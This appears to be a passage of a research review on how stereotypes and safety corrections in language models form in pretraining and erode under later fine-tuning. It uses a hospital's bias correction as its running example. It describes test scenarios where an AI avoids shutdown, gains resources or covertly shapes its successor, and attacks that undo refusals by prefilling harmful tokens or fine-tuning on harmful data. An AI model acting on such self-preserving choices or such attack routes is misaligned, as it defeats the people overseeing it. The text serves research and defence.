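As a simplified picture, suppose that base model i has a latent tendency Lᵢ towards some bias, and that instruction dataset j brings it out with strength gⱼ, so the observed bias is gⱼLᵢ. Before tuning, g is close to zero and tests detect almost no bias. Instruction tuning raises g, and the bias becomes measurable. Which biases appear, and in which direction, still depends on L, which is why models tuned from the same base show similar biases.

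If this picture is right, a suitable prompt should sometimes bring out the bias without tuning. Itzhak and colleagues found one such case when they gave base models a few worked examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one, to show the format. Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as its tuned version's, but the other base models' scores stayed low.

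A latent tendency should also leave a trace in the base model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues gave the base model questions on which a tuned model had either followed a cue or resisted it, and tested whether a simple probe of the base model's activity could distinguish the two groups. They also ran the probe on the same questions without cues, because some questions might just be harder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cue improved the probe's score by 0.01 to 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. In tuned models, a similar probe beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. The trace in the base models was clearest when the user suggested an answer (0.17) and averaged 0.03 for five other cues.

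A simpler explanation for some of the base models' low bias scores is that the models could not do the task. In one of the 2023 tests, GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever the options were. Most of the base models in the cue-following study rarely gave a readable answer when the prompt contained a misleading argument. A model that ignores the content of a question cannot show a bias in how it weighs that content, so a score near zero does not mean it reasons well.

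The latent account therefore has some support for the certainty effect and for users' suggestions, but much less for the other cues, where tuning appears to have added most of the behaviour. The cross-tuning researchers built this distinction into their experiment as an assumption and did not test it separately. Either way, if the hospital tests for framing effects only before fine-tuning, it could miss an error that appears once the model has learned to answer questions properly.

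### Stereotypes before and after tuning

Researchers can measure stereotypes in a base model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The model doesn't have to answer any questions. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, so 50% is neutral.

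Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, applied this test to more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score rose most steeply during roughly the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through midtraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, though some types of stereotype shifted slightly.

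The researchers also compared the model's preferences with word associations in its corpus. They measured association by pointwise mutual information, log[p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y))], which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the corpus linked the group more strongly with the stereotyped word. This correlation appeared within the first 2,000 training steps and persisted after post-training. It is consistent with models learning stereotypes from the same word patterns they learn language from.

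Changing the corpus made only a small difference to overall scores. Five models trained on two web corpora and mixtures of them scored between 61.0% and 63.5% on one benchmark. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral but moved the race scores in opposite directions on two benchmarks. An organisation that switches to another base model trained on web text will probably get a similar overall level of stereotyping, though individual types can vary widely. Even among models that differed only in their random seed, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

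Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, but their evidence shows only that ordinary post-training leaves their measure of bias mostly unchanged. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar stability in larger models. Mistral 7B had a stereotype score of 65.2% both before and after its developer's instruction tuning, and Llama 3 8B went from 67.7% to 66.0%. But training the models specifically to reduce bias removed nearly all of the measured bias.

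The method lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences and raises that of matching sentences that contradict the stereotype. It penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50%, the method swaps the two sets of sentences so the model does not learn the reverse stereotype. The training updates only a LoRA adapter.

The team then trained an add-on on each base model and loaded it into the instruction-tuned version of that model, with no further training. The table compares the results with those from add-ons trained directly on the instruction-tuned models.

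| Instruction-tuned model | Original stereotype score | With add-on from the base model | With add-on trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 53.6% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 50.8% | 48.4% |

The borrowed add-on worked almost as well as the direct one in Mistral and slightly better in Llama, with little effect on the models' general language ability. Liu and colleagues infer that the base and tuned models share an internal representation of the bias that pretraining established. This would fit the stable scores, but the transfer doesn't prove it. Instruction tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so many kinds of add-on might work in both versions. The add-on could also be counteracting the stereotypes without changing whatever produces them.

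The team also claims that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify these biases, but its own comparison weakens that claim. DPO on the same sentences brought Llama's score down to 50% and would have lowered it further if training had continued. The result could still save work, because someone could correct a base model once and share the add-on with everyone who has tuned that model, but each of them would need to test it on their own version.

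### What a model reads about AI

Unlike these studies, *Alignment Pretraining* changed the pretraining data and followed the effect on models' dispositions through post-training. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their pretraining data about AI. The first model's data was ordinary web text. The second's excluded documents that mentioned AI or described menacing non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

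The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the current AI's values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise.

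Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, and adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On the held-back scenarios, the good stories reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering may have left the model with little idea of how an AI should behave in such situations.

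The researchers then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference training. They tested the models with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless. The rates were now 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained on the good stories. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25, but the two models still behaved very differently because of about 1% of their earlier training data. State media might influence models in the same way if they supply enough of the text on a subject.

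Surprisingly, the rate for the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour fell from 51% to 21%, well below the 34% for the model with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model that learns early to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. That may be right, but the rate had already begun to fall early in midtraining, while the model was still reading the same proportion of bad stories, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this.

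The surprising result also depended on when the models saw the synthetic documents. The team trained more models, some of which saw the documents only during midtraining and others only in a final billion tokens of extra training.

| Synthetic documents | When the model read them | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary text | – | 45% | 34% |
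| None, AI text removed | – | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour | Final billion tokens | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Good behaviour | Final billion tokens | 1% | 9% |

Bad stories did lasting harm when they came late. Adding good stories only in midtraining brought the rate down to 14% after post-training. That was about four fifths of the improvement from including them throughout, with a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Without the system prompt, midtraining achieved only about half of the improvement, though good stories in the final billion tokens still achieved about nine tenths. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford to pretrain a model, because they can add such documents to an existing base model. The best timing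 may differ for other kinds of safety data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning.

The experiment has important limits. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the team trained only one of each and could not measure how much results vary between runs. The models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in a real system. Perhaps most importantly, the safety examples in post-training mainly concerned dangerous or toxic requests from users, and few dealt with deception or power-seeking by the AI. Some effects of pretraining may therefore have persisted only because post-training did little to correct them.

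Results for other models support this. With the same system prompt, the tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. They had different pretraining and more extensive post-training, so the comparison is loose, but a developer can evidently reach a low rate on this test in other ways. Pretraining may still add something that post-training alone does not. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a model that learned to reflect on safety in both stages recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one that learned to do so only in post-training.

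### When the fine-tuning data disagrees

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested whether a disposition from earlier training survives fine-tuning. It used an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a fair-trade charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model of about 110 billion parameters received 190 million tokens of midtraining that included documents about the charter, then instruction tuning, and then 8,192 examples of the job. In every example, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the fine-tuning data favoured neither.

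When the team later made the two motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version midtrained on text about profit-seeking chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples had left open which motive the model would follow, and midtraining determined it, much as the synthetic stories did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the effect of 190 million tokens had almost disappeared. It still knew the rules and said it preferred following them to making money, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

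Midtraining also made up only partly for rules that fine-tuning left out. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. Both models followed the five covered clauses almost perfectly, with or without midtraining.

These experiments used an artificial task with very consistent examples, and a disposition that a model has absorbed from millions of web pages may be harder to displace. Some researchers think models generally tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. Still, the results help explain why targeted data corrected biases so much better than ordinary instruction tuning. Earlier training has the most influence where the fine-tuning data gives no clear answer, and a few direct examples can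 outweigh it.

This helps the hospital when its doctors know about a bias and can write examples against it. It is also a reason to check the data carefully. In a set of 20,000 examples, 2% is 400. If that many answers were written in haste, or copied from a source with different priorities, they could undo a good disposition the hospital never knew its base model had.

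## Why a correction can be undone

A correction that the hospital's doctors train into a model may be as easy to undo as the effect of midtraining was in the shipping experiment. Safety training, for instance, often weakens even when a model is later fine-tuned on harmless data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ over what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Their experiments mostly measured whether models refuse dangerous requests, and none directly measured social stereotypes, so applying the results to inherited bias requires some guesswork.

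### A thin layer over intact abilities

A model that stops doing something after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to do it, or it may have kept the ability and learned a small extra step that changes the result. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) call this extra step a wrapper and report in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning typically adds one.

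In one study, researchers worked with small networks whose abilities they could control. They pretrained a network on several tasks with strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting exercises were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned the network to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could therefore get every answer right by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

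Fine-tuning at a low learning rate seems to have suppressed the network's ability to count a's without removing it. The fine-tuned network no longer counted a's correctly, but the ability came back when the team switched off between 5 and 15 neurons, while its counts of b's got worse. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could still recover the number of a's. When the team retrained the network to count a's, it needed about 3,000 steps to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 4,500 for a network that had learned to count b's in pretraining and had not been trained to count a's.

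The researchers next studied models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for two of the removal methods, at the higher of two learning rates, and for a control model whose pretraining data had no twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
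|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists removed by filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and third models wrote twists equally rarely at first, so testing their behaviour would not have distinguished them. But the model that had previously learned to write twists recovered much faster.

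Fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's underlying computation instead of adding a wrapper. When the number of a's did not predict the number of b's, a higher learning rate changed which letters a related network attended to. Wrappers seem most likely when training is gentle and the data lets the model succeed by adjusting what it already does.

The hospital's model could learn a similar shortcut. If it underrates women's chest pain by a fairly constant amount, it could keep the biased judgement and add one level of urgency whenever the patient is a woman. It would pass a test on similar cases but go wrong wherever the original error was larger or smaller. Counting letters is much simpler than clinical judgement, though, and a stereotype is not an ability in quite the same sense.

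### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answer. This may be another way some corrections are shallow.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" gave harmful answers to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and compared the two versions' predictions at each token using KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

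On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with an apology and "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training. The chat model almost never gave a harmful answer unaided, but it did so 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of one.

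Training has an easy way to reach this state. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the first token. Making the first factor tiny is enough to make the whole product tiny, even if the second factor stays the same. Ordinary training data gives a model little reason to change the second factor, because people rarely write an answer that starts by complying and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these all begin with refusals, harmful continuations no longer come up.

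If so, later training only has to change a few tokens to undo the correction. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the early tokens produced by far the largest gradients, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. They then repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, which was much stronger for the first five tokens. After full training, the rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because they intervened on the supposed cause and the effect almost disappeared. The penalty also reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning.

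A correction can go deeper than this. The team trained the chat model on 256 artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time, though the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow safety training as a known property of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds the qualification that a model may represent the harm internally even while it writes a harmful answer. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A linear probe at those tokens could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better the further the answer had gone. The training evidently had a deeper effect than teaching the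 model to apologise, even if the model's output did not show it.

All of this concerns refusals, and a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses. A stereotype, however, can appear in any sentence of a discharge letter. The finding therefore probably applies best to corrections that teach a model to refuse, such as Salimian and colleagues' training on "I can't answer that". Such a correction would have no effect on a letter that opens in the usual way.

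### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that corrections are fragile because they rest on little data. Their 2025 revision divides elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, into two parts. Resistance makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound makes a changed model quick to revert.

Their theory treats training as compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training minimises a loss proportional to the total number of bits needed for the corpus, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the same improvement per token saves more bits on a large dataset than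 on a small one.

The main theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is very large and represents pretraining, D₂ is smaller and represents the correction, and D₃ is a still smaller set that someone adds later. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is much greater than 1, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is much less than 1. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, as the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the small dataset changes about k times as fast as its compression of the large one.

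Suppose a developer uses 550 billion tokens for pretraining and 4 billion for post-training, so k is about 140. The hospital then adds its 10 million tokens, so l is 0.0025. If this raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token, then, ignoring the theorem's constant, we would expect its loss on the post-training data to rise by about 0.14 bits per token. The typical probability of the correct token would then fall by less than 0.1% on the pretraining data and by about 9% on the post-training data.

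Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and by Hooke's law each spring's stiffness times its extension equals that force, so the softer spring stretches further. In the analogy, stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and extension represents the change in divergence between the model's output and that dataset. If the stiffnesses are 550 and 4, the softer spring stretches about 140 times as far.

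To test for resistance, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They saved a copy of each model after each third of the training, then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy was trained on the first copy's answers, and 0.235 when the first was trained on the third's.

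The results are very consistent, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers as training data. If the earlier copies' answers were more predictable, training on them would give a lower loss whether or not the models tended to go back.

The rebound experiments give more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones (unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training started out better but declined faster and ended up worse than models with less. The decline then levelled off, which the team takes as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained behaviour. Rebound also occurred when the team used DPO for the reversal, and when they trained on negative reviews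 before positive ones.

The final ranking doesn't quite fit the spring analogy. A spring stretched further snaps back faster, but it returns to the same length. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes similar experiments in which models behaved more like a spring, returning quickly to about their starting level however long the first round of training had lasted.

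Model size also made a difference. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that performance fell faster at first in the larger ones, then more slowly. A 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. But larger models generally learn more from each example, which could explain the faster fall without any pull towards pretraining. The team's experiment with TinyLlama avoids this problem because it kept model size constant. The developers of this small model had released copies from different points in pretraining, and rebound was stronger after 3 trillion tokens than after 2 trillion.

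### What data volume leaves out

The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. Developers train on them one after another, with no pretraining text during fine-tuning to counteract the new data. With k at 140, post-training data would make up only 0.7% of the combined data, yet post-training has a large effect on how chat models behave. Order also matters, since *Alignment Pretraining* found that stories about badly behaved AI did lasting harm when they appeared late in training but not when they were spread throughout it.

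The constant factor could also be large. The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are far more likely than the rest. A parameter α controls how quickly the tail shrinks. By the paper's own calculation, the ratio between the two rates of change is k/α², not k. The proof requires α to be "sufficiently large" but gives no value. If k were 140, the ratio would be less than 6 for an α of 5 and about 1 for an α of 12.

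The theorem also has a sign problem. The paper defines its normalised compression rate as log M − c, where c is the compressed length divided by the original length and M is fixed for each dataset. A higher rate should therefore mean better compression, but the paper treats it as worse compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that both datasets become easier to compress as the third one grows. The experiments are much better evidence for elasticity than the theorem.

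Even if the theorem is sound, the number of examples alone could not explain why a few hundred sometimes change a model so much. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on different sets of harmless examples from the same collection, each containing 3,000 examples. One set contained the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that called for the largest changes to the weights, and another contained examples with moderate gradients. Attempts to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the large-gradient set and 5.8% after training on the moderate one.

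The large-gradient set also left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18. That fits the direction of change expected under elasticity, but the number of examples can't explain the difference. Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, so they may even have contained fewer tokens. Larger gradients move the weights further, but that doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because Bach and colleagues report that capping the size of the gradients did not solve the problem.

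A few examples may be enough to bring out a behaviour that the model can already produce. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best results from pretrained models took programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter ones.

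The paper's tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it gives no figure for a bias. But if a model can already produce both the biased answer and the corrected one, switching between them in either direction may take very little information.

The variety of the training data may matter more than its volume. Huang and colleagues track the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and divide its change during fine-tuning into a push from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force at each token is

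−p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here p₊ is the probability that the answer will turn out to be aligned, and p₋ is 1 − p₊. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token among aligned answers, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities among all other answers. The sum Σ aᵢ² equals 1 if every aligned answer continues with the same token, and 0.1 if aligned answers are split equally among ten tokens. Suppose p₊ is 0.9 and Σ bᵢ² is 0.1. The force is then −0.89 for a model with one standard refusal and −0.08, less than a tenth as strong, for a model with ten equally common ones.

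To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four safety datasets that ranged from a single fixed template to refusals in many styles. Models with narrower training started at the same level of safety but lost it faster, even when the later data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the experiment supports the prediction but does not confirm the mechanism. It still suggests that a correction may be easier to undo if it repeats one stock answer thousands of times.

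Their other results fit elasticity less well. In one experiment, they trained models to misbehave, used ordinary data to bring their behaviour back to normal, and then trained them on the bad data again. The longer the first round of bad training, the faster the misbehaviour returned. If models simply drifted back to their pretrained behaviour, those that had returned to the same level of behaviour should respond to the bad data in the same way. Fine-tuning apparently leaves traces that behavioural tests do not detect, as in the models that relearned plot twists.

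### The shape of the training landscape

Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task can damage its safety. This is surprising because safety seems to depend on a small number of the billions of directions in which the model's weights can change, and an update for an unrelated task should almost entirely miss them. If 1,000 directions matter in a model with a billion weights, a random update would put about a millionth of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning starts out in a harmless direction and then curves into a harmful one.

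Let θ* be the weights before fine-tuning, g the gradient of the new task at that point, and t the training time. The weights then change by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

The first term is the initial direction of training. The second arises because the gradient changes as the weights move, which bends the path. (∇g)g may point along the sensitive directions even if g has no component in them.

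Springer and colleagues state this as three conditions. Safety must depend on a few directions in which small weight changes have large effects, the new task's gradient must initially avoid those directions, and the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the training path towards them. Under these conditions, movement in the sensitive directions grows with t², where t is training time. The damage to safety is roughly ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to that change. Because the damage depends on the square of the movement, it should grow with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a model could seem safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

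The theorems as stated do not quite establish this law. The bound on the damage has an error term that grows with the cube of the total change in the weights, and therefore with t³. Early in training, when t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could be larger than the t⁴ effect.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. They confirmed that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, and calculated an overlap score to estimate how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, though it missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly predict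 harmfulness. Calculating the score also requires the changed weights, so an organisation would have to train the model first.

The argument depends on the third condition, which would have taken too much computation to measure. The experiments compared finished models, so they did not test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The paper describes the loss of alignment as unavoidable, but its results include exceptions. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, slightly below its original 1.11. The theory may explain how harmless data can damage a correction, but it gives no reason to expect this every time.

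### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose the hospital has corrected its model's bias in urgent referrals, and a year later its engineers train the model on appointment letters. The explanations differ on what determines whether the correction survives.

| Explanation | What decides the damage | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Whether the letters make the old tendency useful again | The bias returns faster than an unbiased model could learn it |
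| First few tokens | How much the letters change the way answers begin | Protecting the opening tokens protects the correction |
| Elasticity | How much data the letters, the correction and pretraining each contain | More pretraining makes the correction easier to undo |
| Curvature | Whether training on the letters bends towards sensitive directions | Damage is slight at first, then accelerates |

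In Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments, performance fell fastest at the start, whereas Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law predicts that damage starts slowly. The two don't directly contradict each other, because Ji and colleagues used data that opposed the earlier training, while the law applies to unrelated data. The letters would be unrelated data, so if the law holds, a reassuring test result early in training would be weak evidence about the finished model.

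The explanations also differ on how the model will behave after retraining. Elasticity implies that the original bias will return, with roughly the same pattern across illnesses as in the base model. The wrapper explanation implies the same if training removes the extra step. Curvature could damage the correction without restoring the old behaviour, and might leave the model with errors that neither earlier version made. The hospital could check this by running its 500 pairs on the base, corrected and retrained models, so it should keep copies of all three and look at results for each illness as well as the average.

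The explanations also suggest different precautions. If the amount of training data is decisive, the doctors should write more examples or choose a base model with less pretraining, which would usually be less capable. If the model has learned a shortcut, more examples of the same kind won't help, and the doctors need examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues' results also support using varied examples, though for a different reason. Protecting the first five tokens makes sense for a model that answers "urgent" or "routine", but probably not for one that writes a page of advice.

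## How corrections fare under further training and compression

A model's weights do not decay. If the hospital runs the same file with the same settings for ten years, the model will treat the 500 pairs of patients as fairly in the last year as in the first. How long a correction lasts therefore depends on how many changes to the model it can survive, and which kinds. The most likely changes are quantization and further fine-tuning. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can make either change without telling its customers.

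A correction can also go out of date even if the weights never change. If medical guidelines change, the model will keep giving the advice that was right when doctors wrote its training examples. A model retrained to discuss a list of censored topics has seen no examples about events that a government starts to censor later. Keeping the correction up to date requires new examples and new tests.

### Debiasing first, fine-tuning afterwards

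Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one team could correct a model and let others fine-tune it without repeating the correction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, on one dataset with a debiasing method. They then replaced the classifier's last layer and fine-tuned the whole network on other data without debiasing.

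Most of their experiments concerned hate-speech detectors that wrongly flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". To correct this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when the group term w is deleted from the sentence x, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero if deleting the term doesn't change the prediction.

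The table shows the remaining bias on 77,000 test sentences built from templates. The score adds up how far each group's false alarm rate differs from the overall rate, so zero is ideal. The data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only, no debiasing | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
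| Both datasets, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, debiasing on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with debiasing | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

A good part of the correction survived further training when the second dataset resembled the first. When the second dataset came from a different site, the bias score also fell without debiasing, so much of the apparent benefit came from training on more hate speech. Debiasing lowered the score by a further 1.8 points in one case and 1.4 in the other, less than the variation between runs. Debiasing during the final round of training worked far better in all three cases.

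The correction carried over less well to a different task. Jin and colleagues debiased a model that predicted occupations from biographies, then trained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 when the first round had no debiasing. But a model that skipped the first round had a gap of 8.0, so training on biographies widened the gap more than debiasing narrowed it.

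Correcting several biases at once was also unreliable. When the team tried to correct three biases in one model, five of six runs with one version of the method produced unusable pronoun classifiers.

Freezing the corrected network and training only a new last layer did not consistently preserve the correction. This reduced the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 in the experiment that went from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the opposite direction. Both classifiers also became worse at detecting hate speech. The researchers suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and relies more on crude cues such as group names.

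These results are more encouraging than those of Steed and colleagues, who found that debiasing a pretrained model made almost no difference after fine-tuning. This may be because Jin's team corrected the model while training it on a task, often one very similar to the later task, whereas Steed's team altered the model before it had learned any task.

Later researchers still disagreed about whether such corrections last. Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, tried to explain the conflicting results by varying the later training data. They debiased BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. They then fine-tuned it on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another and one dataset of toxic comments. In one test,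 they used 10,000 examples and varied the proportion with female words from 0% to 100%. In another, they varied the number of examples from 100 to 10,000.

On a stereotype test where 50 is neutral, the debiased model usually became more biased after fine-tuning, with scores as high as about 55. Smaller datasets increased bias less, and the smallest left the score close to the debiased model's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the debiased model's score is roughly the lowest one can expect after fine-tuning on biased data.

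The researchers attribute the loss to forgetting. The attention heads (the parts of the network that relate words to one another) that contributed most to gender bias differed between the pretrained, debiased and fine-tuned models, so they propose penalising changes to the heads that debiasing had corrected. But their measure of bias in the training data is questionable, because a dataset in which every sentence mentions women isn't obviously less biased than one in which half do. The stereotype test also doesn't show whether the models made more unfair decisions on the new tasks.

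The two studies show that a correction can partly survive further training. But they tested BERT and RoBERTa, small models from 2018 and 2019 that never went through instruction tuning, so their numbers don't reliably predict how much of a correction would survive in a modern chat model.

### A hundred ordinary examples

Experiments on newer models have mostly measured refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary, harmless instructions. They tested the released instruction-tuned models and versions they had trained further on 256 or 10,000 examples of refusing dangerous requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered before and after benign fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset.

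| Model | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
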